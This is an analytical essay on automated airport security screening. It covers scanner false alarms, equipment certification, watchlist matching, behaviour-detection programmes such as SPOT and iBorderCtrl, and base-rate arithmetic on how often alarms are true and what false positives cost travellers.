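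Software then checks that surface for reflections that differ from those expected of a human body. When it finds one, it draws a box on the corresponding part of the generic outline, a fixed drawing that is not based on the traveller's own figure. A coin and a crease at the left hip can produce the same box.

The software can raise an alarm without recognising an object. According to EASA's report, screening equipment in general detects anomalies, and people then have to find out whether they are threats. The same scanner can therefore react to metal, plastic and liquids without having a picture of each, but it also treats harmless anomalies the same as dangerous ones.

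Clothing often causes false alarms. A thick seam, a bunched-up shirt, a row of buttons or metallic thread can reflect enough millimetre waves to look like an object. Sweat has a similar effect because water reflects these waves, making damp cloth less transparent to them than dry cloth. Thick, braided or pinned-up hair scatters the waves and forms a separate surface away from the scalp. In all these cases, the scanner correctly detects that something is there, and the mistake is treating it as suspicious.

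The other source of false alarms is a mismatch between a traveller's body and the body the software expects. According to EASA's report, the uniformity of the human body helps the software separate anatomy from possible threats. But bodies vary, and the software's expectations come from the bodies its developers used. A prosthesis, a medical device, a fold of skin or an arm that the traveller cannot raise may not match them. For years, officers at American scanners pressed a button for "male" or "female" before each scan, and the software applied a different template to each. If a traveller's body did not fit the chosen template, the software could mark a box at the chest or groin even when there was nothing under the clothes. TSA announced in 2022 that it would bring in software without that choice. Travellers can take off a belt that causes an alarm, but they cannot change their bodies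 between trips, so these errors repeatedly affect the same people.

Newer software may do better. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Ortyl writes that current methods can help improve screening regardless of gender and body type. He is a chief engineer at Leidos, which sells screening equipment. He gives no rates, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement is or who benefits.

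### What certification tests

Governments test equipment before airports may use it, so regulators do not have to rely on vendors' claims. In Europe, much of this testing takes place through the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities. Laboratories in the member states run the tests, and ECAC publishes lists of equipment that has met a standard.

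The European Union added prohibited-item detection to its rules in March 2023, with three levels of performance. The first products have only recently reached the lowest-numbered level, Standard 1. ECAC (2026) listed software from SeeTrue at that level in January and a system from Smiths Detection in April. Both companies announced that they had received ECAC certification, and Smiths Detection (2026) added that it clears the way for screeners to look only at bags with an alarm. But ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification", which remains the job of each country's authority. National certification and ECAC listing can be months apart. SeeTrue (2026) says that its software had Dutch certification in April 2025, nine months before the ECAC listing.

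A listing applies to an exact configuration. For the Smiths Detection system, ECAC (2026) names the scanner model, the versions of the detection algorithm, the operating instructions for staff, and the part numbers of the trays, since every scan includes a tray. For body scanners, ECAC's list of security scanners (2026) also has separate entries for different versions of the detection software. A good result for one version therefore does not prove that the next one works as well, and an airport that changes its trays may be operating outside the test conditions.

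The lists show which standard a product met, but not its hit rate or false alarm rate. The EU publishes only a general description of its standards for several technologies, including prohibited-item detection, explosives trace detection and body scanners, and sets the performance requirements in unpublished decisions. For example, the public rules give three levels for cabin-baggage explosives detection, C1, C2 and C3. Passengers must take laptops and liquids out of their bags at C1 and may leave both in at C3, but the share of explosives that a C3 machine must detect is not public.

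This secrecy is reasonable for hit rates, because a table of them by material would show an attacker which materials scanners are most likely to miss. The case is weaker for false alarms. An overall false alarm rate per bag would reveal little about what a scanner misses, and it would let travellers and researchers see the burden the checks impose. However, the two rates reveal more together than separately, and a regulator might cite this as a reason to withhold both.

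The UK Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013), last updated in March 2026, exempts conventional X-ray machines from this kind of approval. These machines only produce a picture for a screener to interpret, so there is no automatic decision to test.

American certification has worked in a similar way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ALERT AATR Final Report* describes a process in which the government certifies the hardware and software together against a specification of the objects to find, which may also set targets for hits and false alarms. When the specification changes, the manufacturer has to repeat certification and may have to alter the machine first. The laboratory considered this too slow for a threat that keeps changing, and proposed certifying adaptable software once and then letting TSA feed in new specifications. The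 2019 prototype was meant to solve the same problem.

The proposal would save a lot of time, but certificates would then cover performance on materials that nobody has tested. Under the present approach, an airport may instead run old software for months because testing of the better version isn't finished. For example, the European Commission had to postpone its October 2025 deadline for upgrading trace detector algorithms by at least a year because laboratories had not finished testing the new ones.

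### From the laboratory to the lane

Even a careful laboratory test may predict a live lane's false alarm rate poorly, because that rate depends on what people pack. In a hypothetical example, an explosives detection system raises a false alarm on 2% of bags without food and 12% of bags with food, such as cheese or chocolate. If one test bag in ten contains food, the laboratory will measure a false alarm rate of 3%. If half the bags at the airport contain food, the same machine with the same settings will have a false alarm rate of 7%. Body scanners' false alarm rates can also shift when travellers change from T-shirts to winter clothes.

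An airport could find this out by running its own trial. CASRA asked vendors whether they test their prohibited-item software after installation. Some run bags containing various prohibited items through the lane, while others are confident enough in their product to skip the check. The Synapse article, though its author has an interest in the matter, sensibly advises buyers to ask for the rates observed in the field as well as in the laboratory, and for the period and number of images behind them.

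As with face matching, staff at a working lane can count false alarms but not misses. The airport therefore sees every day how many false alarms a low threshold causes, but has hardly any evidence of how many misses it prevents.

According to CASRA, software that kept learning while in use might eventually learn never to raise an alarm, because nearly every bag is harmless. All the companies in the survey avoid this by keeping their software fixed during use. They collect feedback from airports, retrain the software themselves and send out an update after any recertification. Managers who see only the queue and the searches that found nothing face a similar pressure toward fewer alarms.

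To measure the hit rate, an airport has to send many test items through the lane without warning the staff. If 90 out of 100 items set off the alarm, the true hit rate is plausibly between about 83% and 94%. If 18 out of 20 do, the range is roughly 70% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether the machine performs as well as it did in the laboratory.

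## Can software identify a dangerous person from records or behaviour?

Software can find a traveller whose name is on a government list, and it can find everyone who fits a description that analysts have written. Nobody has shown that it can recognise a person who intends to attack an aircraft.

When a scanner flags a bag, an officer can open it and see whether the object is a weapon or something harmless, such as a block of cheese. There is no comparable test for an alarm about a traveller's intent. If a search finds nothing, the traveller may be harmless, but may also be an accomplice or on the way to a training camp. The officer lets the traveller go without learning whether the alarm was false.

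Developers have the same difficulty. Liang and colleagues could train their weapons detector by packing real weapons into suitcases, but nobody can send thousands of real attackers past a camera. People who build or test intent-detection systems therefore use substitutes, such as volunteers told to lie or passengers the police arrested for something else. Much of the disagreement is about whether results from these substitutes apply to attackers.

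### Matching names with a watchlist

Secure Flight, the TSA programme that has compared airline passengers with watchlists since 2009, only has to decide whether a traveller is a person on a list. Officials already judged intent when they listed that person. The airline sends the traveller's full name, date of birth and gender, along with passport details if it has them. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the main lists. They include the No Fly List and the Selectee List, which sends people to enhanced screening. Since April 2011, an Expanded Selectee List has generally covered every other record in the terrorist database that has a full name and a full date of birth.

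Date of birth is the main way to tell namesakes apart. If 10,000 people share a name with a man on the list, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days, matching by name alone would flag all 10,000. Adding the year of birth would reduce that to about 167, and adding the full date would leave, on average, less than one.

Exact matching would miss a listed man whose booking contains a typing error, or whose Arabic or Russian name has several English spellings. Software can allow for this by accepting near matches, but it then matches more innocent people. In the same invented example, about 30 other dates differ from the listed one by a single digit. Accepting them all would raise the average number of innocent matches to about 14. This is the same trade-off as with a scanner's threshold, and most of the people wrongly matched have common names.

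A traveller whom the software keeps confusing with someone else can apply for a redress number, which lets the software match them with a list of cleared people. Leyh, a Secure Flight official, told Federal News Network that more than 99% of travellers who supply all the requested data are cleared. At 2.5 million travellers a day, as many as 25,000 could still not be cleared, including correct matches as well as namesakes. Secure Flight also picks some people at random for enhanced screening, so being sent for it does not prove that a traveller matched a list.

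### Selecting people by rule

A watchlist can only contain people officials already suspect. On 25 December 2009, a man who was not in the terrorist database tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. TSA responded in 2010 by writing rules to select travellers whom no official had named.

The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* traces simple behavioural profiles and analysis of ticket purchases back to the early 1970s. Under the 2010 scheme, TSA analysts study intelligence for features that may indicate a higher risk. They work with Customs and Border Protection to turn those features into a rule, such as passengers in a certain age range on flights from a certain country. Software compares travellers' records with the rule, and those who match generally go on a list that Secure Flight uses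 to assign enhanced screening. The software only applies the analysts' judgement about what makes someone risky. GAO notes that TSA has not determined that the people selected are high risk.

Risk assessments can also benefit travellers. Airlines run their own assessments on booking data, and TSA (2015) announced that it would use the results to find more passengers eligible for expedited screening.

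TSA's Silent Partner rules select passengers on flights into the United States. Quiet Skies, a subset of those rules, kept selecting the same people on later domestic and outbound flights, for a limited time or number of flights. From March 2018, TSA prioritized these flights when assigning air marshals. The marshals noted whether the selected passengers fidgeted, sweated, trembled or stared, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). A traveller could therefore be observed because of her itinerary and then have ordinary nervousness added to her record.

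By 2019 TSA had assessed whether the rules worked in one way, by counting the Quiet Skies passengers whom the government later added to its watchlist. This is a poor measure because a place on the watchlist is another official suspicion, and the programme's own surveillance could have contributed to it. The count also left out the 93% of rules that belonged only to Silent Partner. GAO recommended looking at other data, including the results of the extra searches. That would be better, but failing to find a bomb is weak evidence about whether the rule chose the right person.

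Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced the end of Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025, and a House Oversight Committee letter (2025) from that month also refers to its termination. The programme had cost about $200 million a year. In a release from Sen. Paul's office, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said that it had failed to stop a single terrorist. However, attackers are so rare that a good programme might also have stopped none. The lack of performance measures is a more serious objection. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program* cites a 2020 audit by the Homeland Security inspector general that criticised this lack.

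Noem also accused the previous administration of using the programme against political opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees her department, called this a lie in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025). Their dispute is about how officials used the list, not whether rules can find attackers.

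Selection by rule may continue after the end of Quiet Skies, which accounted for only 7% of the rules in 2019. The department told Fox News that it would continue to use other methods to keep air travel safe. Senator Rand Paul, who had investigated the programme, warned at a hearing that it must not return under another name (Paul (2025)).

### A checklist for nervous passengers

TSA's largest attempt to identify dangerous people by their behaviour, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), used officers instead of cameras. By 2012 it employed about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. Its procedure was close to an algorithm, and its record is relevant to software that would watch for the same signs.

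Two officers watched the queue and chatted briefly with passengers. They had learned 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a set number of points. A passenger whose points exceeded a threshold was patted down and had her belongings searched while the officers asked about her trip. This screening took 13 minutes on average. If her points then passed a second threshold, or something else came up, such as a forged document, the officers called the police. In its planning, TSA assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

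The results come from two reviews of TSA's data, by GAO in 2010 and in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

| Period and airports | Passengers referred for a search | Passed on to police | Arrested | Arrests per 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | 151,943 | 14,104 | 1,083 | 7 |
| Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports | about 61,000 | about 8,700 | 365 | 6 |

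TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of the arrests from the earlier period. Of those arrests, 39% were for being in the country illegally, 19% were for outstanding warrants, and most of the rest were for forged documents, drugs and miscellaneous offences. The Intercept (2015) obtained a 2007 TSA document covering five weeks at one large airport, where nearly 90% of the arrests concerned immigration status. Someone with an expired visa has good reason to be nervous around uniformed officers, so the checklist may have detected fear of the officers.

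TSA sent 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for possible ties to terrorism, but it rarely, if ever, learned what they found.

Officers also applied the checklist very differently. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers were not involved in any referral. Of 25 randomly chosen officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently, and five said they had seen passengers selected because of race, national origin or appearance. GAO did not verify those five accounts. Software would apply a checklist consistently, but that would not correct any flaws in the checklist itself.

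### Does the checklist contain anything useful?

Research on lying gives little reason to think software can identify a dangerous person from behaviour. GAO reviewed four analyses that together covered more than 400 studies, and found that people who judge by behaviour recognise deception about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One analysis found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Another found that hand and foot movements, which many people associate with lying, decrease when people lie. An officer who watched for fidgeting would therefore tend to pick the wrong passengers.

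The Department of Homeland Security objected that this research didn't reproduce airport conditions, and said that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies. The first objection has some merit, since a student lying in a laboratory has little to lose. But GAO replied that the studies included high-stakes settings, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. And if SPOT detected only stress, the department would still need evidence that stress distinguishes attackers from people who are afraid of flying or late for their flight.

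The department's best evidence was a study it published in 2011. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT and 71,589 who were supposed to be selected at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. The definitions included carrying forged documents, carrying a serious prohibited item and being arrested, and none required a plan to attack an aircraft.

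The comparison was also unfair in several ways. The officers knew how each passenger had been selected, and may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully. At one airport, officers called out numbers that came to mind instead of following the procedure for random selection. TSA collected 61% of the random sample but 33% of the SPOT sample between July and September, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

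The points system itself would have produced more arrests among passengers selected by SPOT than among those selected at random, even if both groups were equally dangerous. Passengers were arrested only after officers called the police, which required the same points total for both groups. SPOT passengers had already crossed a lower threshold when the search began, whereas randomly selected passengers had few or no points. If the two thresholds were 5 and 8, for example, a SPOT passenger with 5 points would need three more, while a random passenger with none would need eight.

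The same study reported that 14 of 41 individual signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of referrals, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who had no such outcome. GAO considered the underlying data too unreliable to support firm conclusions, so this doesn't prove that those 20 signs point to harmless people, but it does make it hard to defend a scoring system that adds points for them.

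TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites and the like. Only three of the 178 contained valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers into its ordinary screening workforce.

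### Machines that conduct the interview

Some researchers believe that facial microexpressions, which last for milliseconds, reveal emotions a person is trying to hide. Finding them by eye takes hours of work on recorded video. Software could detect them during an interview and combine them with measurements of voice and movement. GAO described such technology in 2013 as promising but at an early stage.

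One of the best-known examples is AVATAR, a kiosk developed by the University of Arizona. An animated officer on the screen asks a traveller questions while sensors record her eyes, voice and movements, and software estimates whether her answers are deceptive. Border agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe have taken part in trials. Its developers have claimed accuracy of roughly 60% to 75%, and sometimes 80%. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers acted out a role, such as lying about their identity or carrying a mock bomb.

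The European Union funded a similar project, iBorderCtrl, from 2016 to 2019, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before their trip, travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while software analysed their small facial movements. An early experiment used 32 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie. The developers reported that the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If that means 24 of 32 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%.

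Even the reported rate would be a poor basis for screening, because it implies that the software would classify about one honest person in four as lying. A journalist who tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019 reported that she answered 16 questions truthfully and that it classified four of her answers as false. This is only one interview, but the result is consistent with the developers' figure.

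Independent critics have objected to the small sample and to the premise that tiny facial movements reveal lies. The volunteers are also a weak test because they had permission to lie and faced no punishment if caught, whereas a real attacker has far more at stake and may have rehearsed his answers. Honest volunteers were presumably calmer than a family about to miss a connection. Lying is also a poor proxy for danger. A traveller may lie about an affair or undeclared cigarettes, and someone who unknowingly carries explosives that a friend hid in their bag can answer every question honestly.

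Neither system has a published validation on people who were planning an attack. Newer names for the technology do not change this. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators, Patel (2023) described emotion and gait recognition as unproven, although American agencies were reportedly using or exploring them. She also reported that intelligence officials who used social media accounts to vet visa applicants concluded that this added "no value". That result is discouraging for checkpoint systems, which have only a few seconds and less information than visa officials do.

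### Deterrence, layers and threats without an object

Defenders of these programmes argue that a scanner can't find a threat that involves no detectable object, such as a hijacker who relies on his hands or an accomplice making a trial run. They also argue that checkpoints have several layers, so no single layer has to catch everyone, and that trained observers may deter attackers who never appear in any statistics.

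Scanners that look for objects do miss dangerous people who carry nothing dangerous, but that doesn't show that behaviour detection can find them. GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times. According to Security Magazine, none of them was stopped. Some were travelling to join or train with terrorist groups, so a scanner would have had nothing to find. According to the same article, they were not attacking those flights, and GAO could not establish whether SPOT officers were on duty at the checkpoints they used. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that officers missed visible signs, and they provide no evidence that such signs exist.

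An extra layer is useful only if it catches attackers whom the other layers miss. For SPOT, it is possible to estimate how many it could have caught if the 2011 study had been right. From 2004 to 2008, officers referred about one passenger in 13,000. If referred passengers were 52 times as likely to be high risk as randomly chosen ones, then high-risk passengers were 52 times as likely to be referred as passengers in general. This gives

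hit rate = 52 × 1/13,000 = 0.4%,

or one high-risk passenger in 250. With the study's lowest multiple of four, it would be about one in 3,250. The hit rate may have been considerably better among passengers whom an officer actually watched, but TSA did not record how many that was. Even so, a layer that was much better than chance could still have missed nearly everyone, because it referred so few people.

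GAO agrees that deterrence is difficult to measure. An attacker might well avoid a checkpoint where officers seem to be studying faces, even if the officers can't identify attackers that way. But random searches would also make his plan less predictable, and they don't depend on a theory of how guilty people behave. To justify the additional cost of behaviour detection, its supporters would have to show that it deters more attackers than the same number of random searches would.

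Records are more useful for identifying a dangerous person when they concern something the person has already done. TSA gave GAO the example of a man who tried to board with a handgun at two different airports within two weeks. Officers found the gun each time and let him go after he gave an explanation that seemed credible. Analysts later saw both reports together, and police arrested him at home. Officers at either checkpoint could not have noticed the pattern, while the analysts could see it from his recorded actions without having to guess his intentions from his face.

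Airport video of people later charged with terrorism offences could directly test part of the theory behind behaviour detection. In 2010 GAO suggested that TSA look for such video to see whether these people had shown any of the signs on the checklist. TSA agreed that this could be informative, although it did not own the cameras and often had no access to the recordings. The recordings would show real plotters at checkpoints, and GAO noted that they might reveal that terrorists generally display no identifying behaviour. Researchers would need to compare the recordings with footage of ordinary passengers without knowing which was which, and a few dozen would be far too few to train software.

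## Why are almost all alarms false, and would better accuracy change that?

Almost all checkpoint alarms are false because real threats are extremely rare. Even a small error rate among millions of harmless bags produces far more alarms than the few real threats do. Better accuracy reduces the number of false alarms, but no realistic improvement would make most alarms true. An alarm that is almost certainly false can still be worth acting on if the response places little burden on the traveller.

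### From the hit rate to the meaning of an alarm

A hit rate of 90% doesn't mean that nine flagged bags in ten contain a bomb. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).

Call the base rate r, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. A share r of all bags contains a threat and the scanner flags a share h of those, so true alarms come from h × r of all bags. The rest, 1 − r, are harmless, and false alarms come from f × (1 − r) of all bags. This gives

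PPV = (h × r) / (h × r + f × (1 − r)).

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020) derives it for medical tests, where having the disease corresponds to carrying a bomb.

Suppose one bag in 10 million contains a bomb, and a scanner detects 90% of bombs but also flags 6% of harmless bags. For every 10 million bags, it raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 600,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 670,000 is true. The table shows how these numbers change as the scanner improves.

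| Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per 10 million bags | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 600,000 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 100% | 6% | 600,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 11 million | about 1 | 1 in 2 |

A perfect hit rate would barely change the result. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, sparing 590,000 travellers a search, but an officer who opened a flagged bag would still almost never find a bomb. For half of all alarms to be true, the scanner could raise a false alarm on only one harmless bag in 11 million. That rate is hard to imagine while some foods have nearly the same density and atomic number as explosives. It would also be hard to prove, because a tester would need to run about 33 million harmless bags without a single alarm to be reasonably confident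 of it.

### Why the base rate matters so much

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council applied a hypothetical lie detector that caught half of the liars to two groups. Among criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty, 81% of the people who failed the test were lying. Among employees, of whom one in 1,000 was a serious security risk, only 0.4% of the people who failed were lying. The council calculated that the base rate (the share of liars in the group) affects the number of false positives per true positive far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It used a simplified model and warned against taking the exact numbers literally, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

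*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) makes a similar calculation for iBorderCtrl, the European system with the animated border guard, using a hit rate of 73.66% and a false positive rate of 24.45%. Its figures imply that 5% of travellers lie, which is far more than the share who carry bombs. Even so, only about 14% of flagged travellers would be lying.

Good intelligence can therefore raise the chance that an alarm is true more than a better scanner can. If police had a reliable tip that one of 1,000 particular bags held a bomb, an alarm from the original scanner, with its 6% false alarm rate, would have about a 1 in 68 chance of being true.

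### What a second check adds

The effect of further checks is easier to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Before screening, the odds that a bag contains a bomb are 1 to 10 million. The scanner flags 90% of bags with bombs and 6% of harmless bags, so it is 15 times as likely to flag a bag with a bomb. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 15, making them about 1 to 670,000.

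If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, another alarm multiplies the odds by 15 again, bringing them to about 1 to 44,000. False alarms fall from 600,000 to 36,000. The hit rate also falls, to 81%, because a bomb now has to trigger both checks.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses an invented air-cargo screener to show how well a second screening stage can work when threats are less rare. About one item in 100 contains a threat. The screener catches 90% of threats but also flags 5% of harmless items, so only 15% of its alarms are true. A better, more expensive second system then examines only the flagged items. After this second check, 78% of the remaining alarms are true, and the two systems together catch 88% of threats. The second system starts from a much higher base rate because the first has already removed most of the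 harmless items.

An airport could also scan the same bag several times. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013) gives the example of a scanner with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If officers searched only bags that set off at least three alarms in five scans, the hit rate would rise to 99.1% and the false alarm rate would fall to 5.8%. This would improve both rates instead of trading one for the other, but the calculation assumes that the scans are independent. The committee thought this reasonable because a bag would shift position between scans.

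Shifting the bag may correct an error caused by the way two objects touch, but a block of cheese has the same density from every angle. Suppose that 500,000 of the original 600,000 false alarms come from belongings that set off the scanner every time, and the rest are due to chance. A second scan would remove 94,000 of the chance alarms and leave 506,000 false alarms, compared with 36,000 if the scans were independent. If the second scan, like the first, missed one bomb in ten, the ratio would improve only from one detected bomb for every 670,000 false alarms to one for about every 625,000. Extra scans also can't find an explosive whose signature is missing from the software.

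The best second check therefore measures something different from the first. Trace tests do this, as does X-ray diffraction, which measures how the atoms in a material are arranged. Neither is perfectly independent of a CT scan, but both are less likely to raise a false alarm on the same cheese that the scan flagged.

Rules that select travellers from records can also flag many innocent people, because someone checked against enough indicators may match several by chance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15, it flags about 226 innocent people in every million, or about 565 a day among 2.5 million travellers. By contrast, the chance of matching 15 specific indicators chosen in advance is about 3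 in 10^35. Correlated indicators also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A late booking, a one-way ticket and the lack of a suitcase may all be due to the same family emergency.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs of both possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and ignoring a true one costs M. If acting always prevents the attack, it is worthwhile on average when the expected loss it avoids is larger than the expected cost to harmless people:

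p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives the rule

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the odds that the alarm is true, and the right side is the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a miss. Doctors use an equivalent rule to decide whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, whose version is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm).

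The costs here are illustrative. If a miss costs $1 billion and a bag check costs $5, the ratio of the check's cost to the cost of a miss is 1 to 200 million. The odds that the alarm is true, 1 to 670,000, are far higher than that, so the check is worthwhile. If the action instead costs an innocent person $50,000, perhaps through a lost job after a long detention, the ratio is 1 to 20,000 and the same alarm does not justify it. The break-even cost is about $1,500 per false alarm, and it is proportional to both the cost of a miss and the odds that the alarm is true.

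| Assumption | Odds that the alarm is true | Break-even cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, with a miss at $1 billion | 1 to 670,000 | $1,500 |
| Miss costs $100 million | 1 to 670,000 | $150 |
| Miss costs $10 billion | 1 to 670,000 | $15,000 |
| A second, independent check also raises an alarm | 1 to 44,000 | $22,500 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 1 to 11,000 | $90,000 |

The last row seems to justify the $50,000 action only in comparison with doing nothing. If officers first search the bag, and the search finds nine bombs in ten, the $50,000 action can prevent only the attacks that the search misses. For a bag that passes the search, the break-even cost falls to about $9,000. The rule is also based on total cost, regardless of who bears it, so an action that passes it can still be unfair.

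A scanner whose alarms lead to a $5 check is not necessarily useless just because most of those alarms are false. Cazares advises against rejecting a system for a low PPV alone, and Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* likewise denies that frequent false alarms are a reason to stop screening for rare events. In *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that base rates make tests for airplane terrorists "useless" because false positives vastly outnumber real ones. His argument is much stronger against the TSA programme he was criticising, which was meant to detect criminal intent, than against such a scanner. No search can settle a traveller's intent, so acting on the alarm either prevents little or burdens the traveller heavily.

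The harms of misses and false positives should also determine where to set the threshold. The National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) gives an invented example of a cancer test in which a miss is ten times as harmful as a false positive. If 10% of people have the disease, the best threshold gives a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the best threshold is much stricter, with a hit rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 1%.

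For the airport scanner, one additional percentage point on the hit rate is worth $10 million per 10 million bags. If each false alarm costs $5, one additional point on the false alarm rate costs $500,000, so it would be worth accepting up to 20 more points of false alarms for one more point of hits. If each false alarm costs $100, it would be worth accepting only one. Choosing a sensible threshold therefore requires knowing what will happen to the people the machine flags. If an airport makes the consequences of an alarm harsher, the trade-off changes even if the threshold and software stay the same.

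### If the base rate is unknown

The assumed rate of one bomb in 10 million bags is probably much too high. If each of the 2.5 million daily travellers in the United States carried one bag, that rate would mean a bomb every four days. A National Academies report on explosives detection, written before the newer technology had proved itself in airports, suggested that there might be only a few bombs a year in over a billion bags. At three bombs per billion bags, about one in 22 million of the original scanner's alarms would be true, and the break-even cost would fall from $1,500 to $45.

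The cost of missing an explosive is also uncertain. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* notes the lack of meaningful data on the costs of explosives on board and on some of the probabilities needed for a full risk analysis.

This uncertainty makes any precise PPV unreliable, but it has little effect on the main conclusions. One bag in 16 would have to contain a bomb for half of the original scanner's alarms to be true. The $5 check is worthwhile unless bombs are rarer than one in 3 billion bags. The $50,000 action is worthwhile only if at least one bag in about 300,000 contains a bomb, which would mean eight bombs a day in the American example. The uncertainty matters more for actions with costs in between, such as a $100 search, which is worthwhile at the assumed base rate but not at three bombs per billion bags.

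### If attackers respond to screening

The calculation uses a fixed hit rate for the scanner, but an attacker can choose what to carry. The National Academies committee that examined repeated scans also noted that the scanners were tuned to detect only certain explosives. If attackers' choices cut the real hit rate from 90% to 30%, about one alarm in 2 million would be true and the break-even cost would drop to $500. Harmless travellers would still set off as many false alarms as before.

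An attacker who understands two checks may look for an item that passes both. Both checks can then miss his bag even if their errors on ordinary bags are independent, so tests with ordinary bags would overstate the protection the two checks provide together.

### If screening deters attacks

Deterrence lowers the base rate, which reduces PPV because a larger share of alarms are then false. Suppose that without screening, ten bags in every 10 million would contain a bomb, and that screening deters nine of the ten attackers. The scanner then finds 0.9 bombs on average, and the nine deterred attacks are not counted. A programme can therefore have a low PPV whether it deters most attackers or none.

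Deterrence can raise the value of a policy of responding to alarms, because attackers would presumably notice if officers started to ignore them, but it doesn't make a particular alarm more likely to be true. If responding to all 600,000 alarms deterred one additional attack, each response would be worth about $1,700 more, which would roughly double the break-even cost. That strengthens the case for a bag check, but to justify the $50,000 action, the policy would have to deter about 29 additional attacks for every 10 million bags.

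Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe, so it is a weak argument for accepting many false alarms. The National Research Council suggests that a polygraph programme could deter spies even if its threshold were so lenient that it caught few of them, especially if they didn't know where the threshold was. The effect would shrink if everyone knew that nobody ever failed the test. The council also warns that relying too heavily on an imperfect test can lead an organisation to relax its other security measures, a harm that the number of alarms doesn't measure.

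## What does a false positive cost, and who pays?

Most false positives at a checkpoint delay a traveller by a few minutes, and the search that delays her also corrects the mistake. At the other extreme, one wrongly completed form kept a Stanford doctoral student out of the United States for years. The earlier calculations used round figures of $5 for a bag check and $50,000 for an action that makes an innocent person lose her job. The real consequences vary just as widely, and some travellers face them far more often than others.

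### From a short delay to a place on a list

| What happens to a harmless traveller | What she loses | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes' delay | Time | It ends by itself |
| An opened bag | Time and some privacy | The officer closes the bag, but has seen what is in it |
| A pat-down | Physical privacy | Nobody can undo it, though it is soon over |
| A missed flight | Hours or days, and perhaps the price of a ticket | The airline can rebook her, but she may miss a funeral or an interview |
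| Questioning or detention | Her freedom for some hours, and perhaps her reputation | Police can release her, but not erase the experience |
| A lasting place on a list | The ability to fly, and sometimes a visa or a job | Only the government can remove her, which can take years |

After the first three, the traveller walks on to her gate once the officer has finished, but after the last three she needs help from an airline, the police or a government agency.

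People would rank these harms differently. TSA generally lets travellers choose a pat-down instead of the body scanner, and some prefer it. Others might rather miss a flight than have a stranger touch them. US rules generally require airlines to turn away anyone who does not consent to a search.

The burden of a pat-down also depends on how officers carry it out. TSA's *Special Considerations*, an advice page archived in 2013, told travellers with prostheses that an alarm might lead to a thorough pat-down, and that they could ask for a private screening at any time. Travellers who wear loose religious headwear, such as a turban or headscarf, may pat it down themselves so that nobody else touches it. They still lose time, as an officer then swabs their hands for traces of explosives and passes a hand-held metal detector over the headwear.

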